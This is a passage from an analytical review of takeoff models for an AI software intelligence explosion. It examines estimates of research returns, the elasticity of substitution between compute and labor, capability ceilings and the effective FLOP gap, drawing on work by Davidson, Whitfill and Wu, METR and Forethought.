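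The size of the bias depends on how the company measures progress. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3. A fairer test compares the algorithms at 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match what the 2026 algorithms achieve with 10^25, so the gain is 2.5. With Tadepalli's denominator, using this smaller gain lowers r from 1.40 to 1.07.

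Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. This seems to me a good reply to the 0.09 figure, since an explosion would start with the large amounts of compute that companies already have, and many techniques that depend on scale already work at that level. But even a small bias could matter, because Tadepalli's estimate is only 7% above the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show how large the bias is.

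### What counts as research input

The choice of denominator affects r at least as much. Staff at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23%. Dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by the sector's logarithmic growth rate would make r about 4.4. Staff growth at leading companies is the better match for progress at the frontier, although these companies also learn from research done elsewhere.

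The ratio also compares different periods. Tadepalli's staffing figures mostly cover the time since late 2022, while the main efficiency measure starts in April 2024. This could skew the ratio if hiring sped up or slowed down in between.

Counting compute as a research input makes a bigger difference to r. Ho and Whitfill consider a version that includes both people and experiment compute, weighted by their shares of research spending. Compute gets about two thirds of the weight and grows 3.7-fold a year, so total research input grows at a log rate of about 1.15 a year, which lowers r to 0.80.

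Even this may overstate the case for an explosion, since compute would then stop growing and only labor would continue to increase. With the Cobb-Douglas formula and a one-third weight on labor, the return to labor alone would be about a third of 0.80, or 0.26. Forethought's medians fit the same formula but give labor a higher weight of 0.5. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2, compared with 2.4 if compute grew in step with labor.

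When Davidson and Houlden adjust the historical figure for compute no longer growing, they lower it by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of such experiments researchers could run each year has not risen much. If that is right, growing compute contributed less to past progress than the spending shares suggest, and losing that growth would slow progress less. Whether r is 0.3 or above 1 depends partly on this claim about which experiments matter.

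### Whether past returns will last

Every estimate in the table comes from research by people, but simulations apply it to research by AI. Diminishing returns may be steeper when AI does the research. Forethought points out that if full automation could speed up software progress 30 times, less capable AI may by then have sped it up 10 times and used up many of the easier improvements. Returns could also be higher, because AI might become better than any person at choosing which experiments to run. Tadepalli's model can represent this advantage only as an efficiency gain on an existing task.

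Tadepalli's calculation treats research input as human labor, on the grounds that AI did little of the work over the period it covers. As AI does more of the research, counting only people leaves out a growing share of the input. The same calculation on data from 2026 would therefore give a higher estimate of r even if the difficulty of research had not changed.

### The faster pace of 2026

AI progress sped up in 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, which faster growth in training compute did not explain. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current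 acceleration to help from AI.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the speedup. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Since each company had one doubling, Anthropic's might just reflect the same change in training methods, made later. Epoch AI also found that three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

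#### OpenAI's loss data

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is a separate piece of evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

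Multiplying the numerator of r by seven would be a mistake, because loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when its software improves. Converting loss into software efficiency requires the compute behind each model and a curve relating compute to loss. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers one explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in 2026 it may have applied the accumulated research and unused compute all at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and averaging over the whole period would give a fairer rate.

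Loss also does not reflect progress in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

#### What this means for r

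Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The last stage is the closest to r, the returns to research, when r is measured as a ratio of growth rates. If AI supplied most of the extra effort in 2026, effort and progress rose together, and there is little reason to change the estimate of r. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of r, because the same effort would then have produced more progress. Davidson raises the estimate for this stage only slightly, and the estimate for the first stage by more.

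A new training method can speed up software progress for a year or two without making later ideas any easier to find. An estimate of r from those years would then be too high for the period a simulation covers.

Accelerating software progress can also bias estimates of λ/β downward. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input gives λ/β exactly only when software improves at a steady rate. If that rate is rising, research input is growing faster than needed to offset ideas getting harder to find, so λ/β is higher than this ratio. This assumes that research input is measured correctly, including work done by AI, which headcounts miss.

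Seeing how long the faster pace of software progress lasts would help most in estimating r. Suppose a one-time increase in research input doubles the growth rate of software from 0.92 to 1.84 a year, and research input then stays at its new level. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.8 (r = 1), the growth rate would fall back to 0.92 in about eight months. With β = 0.3 (r ≈ 2.7), the same fall would take almost two years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the faster pace there dates only from about October 2025. Research input also kept growing over that time, which would hide a slowdown even if r were low.

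## Substitution between compute and cognitive labor

A high r (the returns to software research) does not produce an explosion if research input R stops growing. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in a software explosion their number multiplies while the compute for experiments stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, determines how far extra labor alone can raise R. The arithmetic is easier with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

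### The limit on research input

Suppose labor and compute have equal weights, and set compute to 1. The constant-elasticity formula becomes

R = [0.5 · L^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. R therefore approaches 2^(−1/ρ) and can't exceed it, even with infinitely many researchers. At ρ = 0 the formula is R = L^0.5, so R grows without limit as labor grows. The table shows R after labor has grown from a starting level of 1.

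| ρ | σ | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Labor ×100,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13.4 | 34.1 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

When ρ is near zero, small changes in it move the limit a lot. Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.15 triples the limit, although σ rises only from 0.83 to 0.87. Over the first tenfold increase in labor, however, the two values of ρ give almost the same R.

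The limit also depends on the weights. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Duplicated effort lowers the maximum speed of progress further, because speed is proportional to R^λ. With λ = 0.6, a limit of 32 on research input means progress can be at most 8 times as fast.

A company could get more experiment compute by taking chips away from its AI researchers. But the limit on R rises only in proportion to experiment compute, so if experiments already use half the chips, giving them the rest can at most double that limit.

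### When growth stops accelerating

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that compute is fixed. With a as the weight on labor, their conditions are:

| Elasticity between compute and labor | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
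| σ exactly 1 | r > 1/a |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last row follows from the law of progress. Once R is close to its limit, the growth rate of software is a constant times A^(−β). If β is positive, so that ideas get harder to find, growth slows as software improves, however large r is. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

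Acceleration ends well before R reaches its limit. Forethought's median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, give r = 2.4 for labor and compute combined. Growth then speeds up only while 1% more labor adds more than 1/2.4, or 0.42%, to research input. At the start, with equal weights and equal inputs, 1% more labor adds 0.5%, and that figure falls as labor becomes plentiful. If AI does all the research, growth peaks when software has improved by a factor of

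(r − 1)^(−1/ρ)

At r = 2.4, growth in software efficiency peaks when software is 2.0 times as efficient as at the start for ρ = −0.5, 5.4 times for ρ = −0.2 and 837 times for ρ = −0.05. At ρ = −0.2, the peak growth rate is 4% above the starting rate, and growth falls back to its starting rate once software is 30 times as efficient.

A sudden jump in labor can still produce a lot of progress even if the pace slows afterward. Suppose software has been getting 2.5 times as efficient each year, and AI multiplies research labor a thousandfold on the day it takes over the research. At ρ = −0.2, software progress becomes 4.1 times as fast and then slows, producing about three years' worth of progress in the first year. At ρ = 0, it becomes 7.9 times as fast and keeps accelerating, producing about ten years' worth.

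### Different elasticities with the same name

Takeoff models contain more than one elasticity of substitution. One describes how well cognitive labor replaces research compute, and another describes how well work on some tasks replaces work on others.

| Model | Between research compute and labor | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | σ ≈ 0.87 (ρ ≈ −0.15) | σ ≈ 0.33 (ρ ≈ −2), for coding |
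| Kwa's model | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 0 |
| Forethought model | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | not modeled |
| GATE | not given separately | σ = 0.61 |
| Tadepalli's model | not modeled | σ = 0.61, from GATE |

A low elasticity of substitution between tasks also limits research, but the limit rises as AI learns more tasks. Suppose AI does half the tasks at no cost and people do the rest. Total output is 2 times what the same people could produce alone at σ = 0, 2.8 times at σ = 0.33 and 5.9 times at σ = 0.61. When AI does 99% of the tasks, the multiples are 100, about 1,000 and about 134,000. Automating more tasks does not raise the limit set by scarce experiment compute in the same way, because it adds labor but no chips.

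Even at σ = 0, the least favorable value, the capability return is about 1.35 with Tadepalli's other inputs at their central values, still above the threshold of 1. The elasticity between tasks accounts for only 2% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's simulations. Because those simulations leave out compute for experiments, the 2% does not show how much a compute bottleneck matters.

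Kwa chose ρ = 0 between labor and compute partly because the choice makes little difference in that model. According to METR, the ratio of effective labor to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period the model covers. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labor gives R = 10 at ρ = 0 and 6.8 at ρ = −0.15, a modest gap. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objected that ρ = 0 would allow infinite compute to produce infinite progress with a fixed staff. Kwa found this less implausible than Lifland did, since unlimited compute might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Kwa's argument about the ratio assumes that compute keeps growing, so it does not apply to a software explosion, in which labor might grow a thousandfold or more while compute stays fixed.

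A third σ appears in work on how much AI already helps researchers. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* uses σ for how well time spent coding replaces time spent on other work. It starts from an eightfold rise in code output and estimates that researchers have become about 2.8 times as productive. If coding and other work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects largely cancel, so the estimate changes little with σ. This result depends on the eightfold figure and does not apply to the σ between compute and labor.

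### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ between research compute and labor at leading AI companies. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per worker when the ratio of wages to the price of compute rises. If the elasticity is constant, each 1% rise in this ratio raises compute per worker by σ%. They therefore estimated σ as the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per worker to the logarithm of the ratio, with a separate intercept for each company.

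In the first version, research compute itself is the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs. The estimate is σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. That number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Training runs grew so fast that experiments of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gives an estimate of σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without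 more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
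| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The instrument in the last row isolates changes in pay caused by the local job market rather than by the companies' own research. Most of the standard errors are clustered by company, a method that is unreliable with only four companies. A Monte Carlo calculation gives larger standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42 for the main estimates.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so it does not meet their condition for an explosion. Better algorithms could produce an estimate like this by letting each chip do more research, because the effective price of compute would then have fallen faster than the rental price. With equal weights, σ = 0.89 implies a limit of about 325, so compute would hold research back only after a very large increase in labor.

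Whitfill and Wu's data are weak in several places. The staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. For most companies and years, they estimated wages from job postings, salary websites and similar sources, and they had to guess which chips each company was using. Research compute is the roughest variable. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

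If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the slope is unaffected. The bigger problem is that a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. The second version therefore estimates how labor and experiments substitute for each other from data in which the number of experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

They don't choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to about zero. A year later, both wrote with Cunningham and colleagues that the findings were inconclusive. This is a reason to run a takeoff simulation with σ both above and below 1, and the estimates don't support giving either side much more weight.

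### Arguments against a tight bottleneck

Before that study, the debate relied on evidence from other industries. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 between capital and labor in American manufacturing, or ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economic estimates of ρ are a weak guide to AI research. Those estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

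Economists typically estimate the substitution parameter ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion could multiply labor a thousandfold. With equal weights and fixed capital, doubling labor raises output by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0. Multiplying labor by 1,000 raises output 4.9-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 31.6-fold at ρ = 0. A small measurement error therefore becomes a very large forecast error, and ρ may not stay constant over such a range.

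This objection does not favor either side. Suppose research input grows with the square root of labor until it reaches 20 times its starting level, then stops because researchers are getting all they can from each experiment. Data on any increase in labor up to 400-fold would fit σ = 1 perfectly and would not reveal the limit.

Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier over time. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and a ρ of zero fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested that companies need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years. This argument assumes that better methods exist, and the history of other industries can't show that they do for AI experiments.

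The extra labor in an intelligence explosion would also be smarter and faster, but the economic estimates cover only increases in the number of workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. The AI Futures Model includes part of this effect as research taste.

Davidson next infers ρ from the maximum speed that progress could reach with unlimited labor. Researchers could then run smaller experiments, design them better, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the software. Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which rules out ρ below about −0.3 and makes anything below −0.2 doubtful. Davidson recognizes that a skeptic can accept a low maximum. Because this method bases ρ on a judgment about how fast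 progress can go, a simulation that uses the resulting value can't provide independent evidence for that speed.

Finally, the constant-elasticity formula treats research as one process limited by its scarcest input. Davidson thinks AI companies may have several separate routes to better software, such as extrapolating from small experiments or getting AI to generate its own training data, and need only one that uses little compute. But the routes that use little compute may run out first, leaving ideas that researchers can test only in large experiments.

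Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Even within this narrow range for ρ, research input already differs by a factor of three between the two ends when labor increases a thousandfold. In the earlier example of a sudden jump in labor, a ρ of −0.2 gives about three years of progress in the first year, while a ρ of 0 gives about ten.

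### If experiments get cheaper

So far the fixed input has been compute, but researchers need experiments. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, if the models it tests are no more capable than before. Labor and experiments then both grow in proportion to A. The constant-elasticity formula doubles R when both inputs double, so R also grows in proportion to A, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1 for any value of σ.

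The two inputs need not grow at the same rate. Suppose AI labor grows in proportion to A but the number of experiments grows as A^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the slower input eventually limits progress, and an explosion requires rκ > 1. With r = 1.2, κ must be above 0.83, and with r = 2.4 it must be above 0.42. So a modest reduction in compute per experiment is enough if r is high, but if r is near 1, compute per experiment must fall almost as fast as compute per unit of AI labor.

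The usual reply is that companies need to test ideas on models close in size to their best. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute those tests need, but they also raise the capability of the leading training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments that fit on the same chips does not change. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* about Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which the efficiency gain cancels out. A company could avoid the problem for a while by keeping capability fixed and using less compute to train and run the same model. This would give it more AI researchers, though not more capable ones.

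Forethought also responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. It adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. A skeptic can object that labor may have been the scarcer input for most of that time. If so, having fewer experiments would have done little to slow progress then, but the number of experiments could still become the bottleneck once AI makes labor plentiful.

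Small experiments may also fail to reveal the scale-dependent techniques that can inflate estimates of r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats such techniques as a compute bottleneck that earlier analyses left out. Cunningham and colleagues give a case more extreme than real techniques, in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms stop raising capability once A reaches T. Even perfect substitution between labor and experiments would not help, because using further discoveries would require more training compute.

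Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the leading training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and further research might improve those methods.

### Measuring the elasticity directly

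Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would cost less with AI labor in place of human labor. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

The manager survey could help set the weights by measuring how much each input matters now. It could not provide much information about σ, because managers would have to distinguish a 38% gain from a 41% gain to tell ρ = −0.4 from ρ = 0. The experiment would need larger differences in labor. Ten times the labor on the same compute gives 2.4 times the research input at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times at ρ = 0, a gap that a company might be able to detect.

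## Capability ceilings and the distance to be covered

The returns to software research and the elasticity between labor and compute determine whether progress accelerates. The amount of progress in a run and the run's length also depend on how far AI must improve to reach the end milestone and how far software can improve before it hits a limit, called the capability ceiling. Tadepalli's condition for an explosion ignores ceilings, but a simulation that outputs years of progress needs one.

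### Same returns, different ceilings

Forethought's simulation applies two rules after every doubling of software:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

next r = r − r₀/N

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling, where r reaches zero. Doubling the labor multiplies the pace by 2^p, where p has a median of 0.3.

Suppose two runs start with r = 2 and p = 0.3, and the first doubling takes a month in each. The ceiling is 2 factors of ten (6.6 doublings) away in one run and 10 factors of ten (33.2 doublings) away in the other.

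| | Ceiling 2 factors of ten away | Ceiling 10 factors of ten away |
|---|---|---|
| Software after 3 months | 10 times better | 10 times better |
| Software after 12 months | 100 times better (the ceiling) | 20 million times better |
| Shortest doubling time | 23 days | 10 days |

The two runs start with the same value of r and are almost identical for three months, but after a year they differ by a factor of 200,000.

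Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. Under these rules, that happens after software has covered a share 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. The share is one half if r starts at 2, but only one sixth if it starts at 1.2, Forethought's median. A starting r slightly above 1 therefore gives only a short period of acceleration unless the ceiling is very far away.

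### How Forethought set the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the ceiling in two stages, using human learning as a reference point. They estimated that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 calculations, and assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28, making its training 10,000 times less efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, they allowed for a gap of anywhere from 100 to 1 million times.

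They then listed ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain.

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints on wiring and learning rules | 3 to 100 times |
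| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most explicit reasoning behind it. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. A rule of thumb for language models calls for about 20 data points per parameter. If that rule applied to brains, a model could match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute.

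Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 4 factors of ten, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave the product of the high ends as 12 factors of ten. After a reader pointed out the error, Davidson corrected the product but kept the upper limit of 10, so that limit is a judgment only loosely based on the listed ranges.

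Adding the two stages gives a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat this distance as 6 to 16 years of AI progress. They draw it uniformly from that range, with a median of 11 years.

### The effect on the headline result

Davidson and Houlden draw the simulation's other inputs (the initial speed-up, r and p) from log-uniform distributions. They assume software doubled every three months before automation, so the median speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The table gives the unrounded results.

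| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The three-year result barely depends on the ceiling, which is always at least six years away. If r stayed at 1, a run would need software to improve six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up is greater than six in 60% of the draws.

In 40% of draws the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so no value of r can produce ten years of progress in those draws. In the comments on the paper, Forethought's Davidson described a test that raised the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 factors of ten to 16. The chance of three years' progress hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of 15 years' progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

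Forethought also published two variants of the model. One makes training runs shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the software gains. It gives a 19% chance of ten years of progress in one year, against 17% without the change. The other starts earlier, with AI that only partly automates research, and gives 32%. But Davidson and Houlden raised the median r in that variant from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 years to 14. Davidson noted that with the original inputs, this variant produces a slower takeoff than the main model, so the higher probability comes from the new inputs.

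The AI Futures Project gives limits on intelligence less importance and leaves them out when calculating b, the ratio of successive doubling times. Its modelers say these limits slow the path to superintelligence somewhat but usually don't affect it greatly. This is compatible with Forethought's result because one output is the time to reach a milestone and the other is the progress made in a year. A limit well beyond a milestone barely delays reaching it but can still cap a year's total progress. Growing compute also makes a run of the AI Futures Model less dependent on software.

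The ceiling matters a great deal if the milestone lies near it. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that the superintelligence in *AI 2027* is ten years of progress above their starting point. On that estimate, software alone could not reach it in 40% of their draws.

### How r falls on the way to the ceiling

The rule for lowering r is a separate assumption from the ceiling. Under Forethought's rule, r depends on the number of doublings left before software reaches the ceiling. When software has covered half of the doublings, r is half its starting value.

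Alternatively, r could depend on the linear distance, the share of the ceiling's level that software has not yet reached. Software at a tenth of the maximum would then keep 90% of its original r, even though only one more tenfold improvement was possible. The S-shaped logistic curve that Ord uses to illustrate saturation behaves similarly, with growth slowing noticeably only near the top.

With a ceiling 10 factors of ten away and a starting r of 2, the two rules give these results:

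| | Logarithmic distance | Linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a billionfold improvement | 18 months | under 10 months |
| Shortest doubling time | 10 days | about 1 day |
| Ceiling | 10 billion times | 10 billion times |

The ceiling is the same in both columns because the modeler sets it separately. Under the linear rule, software keeps accelerating through almost the whole distance to the ceiling, whereas under the logarithmic rule it slows down over the second half. The one-day doubling time is also a reason to doubt the linear rule, since a real process would probably hit its minimum generation time before doubling that fast.

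Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r could fall differently, and possibly faster, than in their model. It might stay near its current value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or it might fall long before then, perhaps because many further improvements need enormous experiments. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that r would drop below 1 during ten orders of magnitude of progress, even if it began above 1.

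A reader reran the simulation to test the effect of the gradual decline in r. Holding r constant until software hit the ceiling raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 33%, and removing the ceiling raised it to about 60%. The gradual decline lowered the chance of three years' progress by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's earlier model centers on a different distance, the effective FLOP gap. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and researchers count compute in FLOPs. The gap is how many times more compute it would take to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%, using 2020 algorithms for both. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

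The *Takeoff speeds report* starts with a simple formula:

time to cross the gap = size of the gap / growth rate of effective compute

Suppose spending on training grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and hardware and software each improve at 40%, for a total of 110%. A gap of 6 factors of ten would then take about 13 years to cross, and Davidson's best guess of 4 would take about 8. The full model's feedback loop shortens these times.

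Several kinds of evidence inform the guess of 4:

- Comparing different language benchmarks and kinds of AI training suggests a gap of about 5 factors of ten, and possibly as many as 8.
- Comparing the brains of different animals suggests about 3.
- The relationship between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 or 3.
- Practical difficulties in automating only part of a job point to a smaller gap, because AI might do little useful work until it can do nearly all of it.

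Davidson would not be surprised by 1 or 8. His guess falls to 2 or 3 if AI that can do everything needs only 10^30 operations to train, and rises to 5 or 6 if it needs 10^38 or more.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* called the gap probably the model's most important input and thought Davidson had underestimated it. They argued that several of the estimates are lower bounds, so Davidson should use the largest of them instead of something like an average. Human ability at Go, for example, is weak evidence about the gap between the easiest and hardest paid tasks. The reviewer still thought there was a good chance of a faster takeoff than the model predicted, because a new technique could bring a sudden jump that the model's equations can't represent.

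#### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

A smaller gap shortens the takeoff. If the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a smaller gap also delays full automation, because the 20% threshold moves closer to the full-automation threshold and AI starts helping later.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that full automation needs 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, and that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. After that, it grows by one order of magnitude a year because AI helps.

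| Assumption | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 100% of tasks | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 | Year 12 | Year 16 | 4 years |
| Gap of 2, same requirement for 100% | Year 16 | Year 18 | 2 years |
| Gap of 2, same requirement for 20% | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 years |

The effect of changing the gap depends on which end is held fixed. Halving the gap delays full automation by two years in the second row and brings it forward by two years in the third. The takeoff lasts two years in both. Davidson's model works like the second row, because the training requirement for full automation is a separate input.

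### Evidence about where the limits lie

The human brain is the best evidence that software can still improve a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that people learn very roughly 100,000 times more efficiently than language models, a gap within Forethought's range for the first stage. Such comparisons depend on uncertain estimates of how much computation the brain does. If the comparisons are roughly right, a more efficient way of learning exists, but AI researchers may not be able to find it or run it on the chips they have.

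Evidence about how far software could go beyond the brain is much weaker. Davidson used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, to estimate that computing hardware could become about a million times more energy-efficient than the brain. Some unconventional computers could go beyond this limit. But a software explosion takes place on existing chips, and the estimate doesn't show how efficiently software could use them.

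Past progress doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI found a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years for models at the level of GPT-2, but no examples of much larger gains. This gain measures how much less compute researchers need to reproduce an old level of ability. The ceiling concerns how much more ability they can get from the same compute, which may have more room to grow. A reader suggested transistors as a precedent, since their cost fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had produced, so much of that improvement was catching up.

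Another reader asked why the range for fundamentally better learning algorithms was 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded" and that a much wider range for the ceiling would be fair. The estimate came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess at the gains and having others review the results. Davidson thought a week of research and interviews could improve it substantially.

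Ord lists limits on neural networks, silicon chips and available training data, any of which could stop progress well before the limits of intelligence itself. Forethought's list of gains includes better data, but Davidson thinks one of the model's biggest weaknesses is the lack of careful thought about where that data would come from. AI would have to create much of it, and there may be no other source as easy to use as the internet.

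## The shape of the curves

Two runs with the same inputs can produce very different results if their equations differ, as happened with the logarithmic and linear rules for lowering r. Most takeoff models let users change the numbers with sliders but not the equations. The choice of equation matters most for the growth of time horizons, the link between capability and automation, and research taste.

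### Time horizons that become infinite

If a time horizon grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time. Superexponential growth is anything faster, so the word covers any number of curves. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, included one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. All of the doublings together take

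4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

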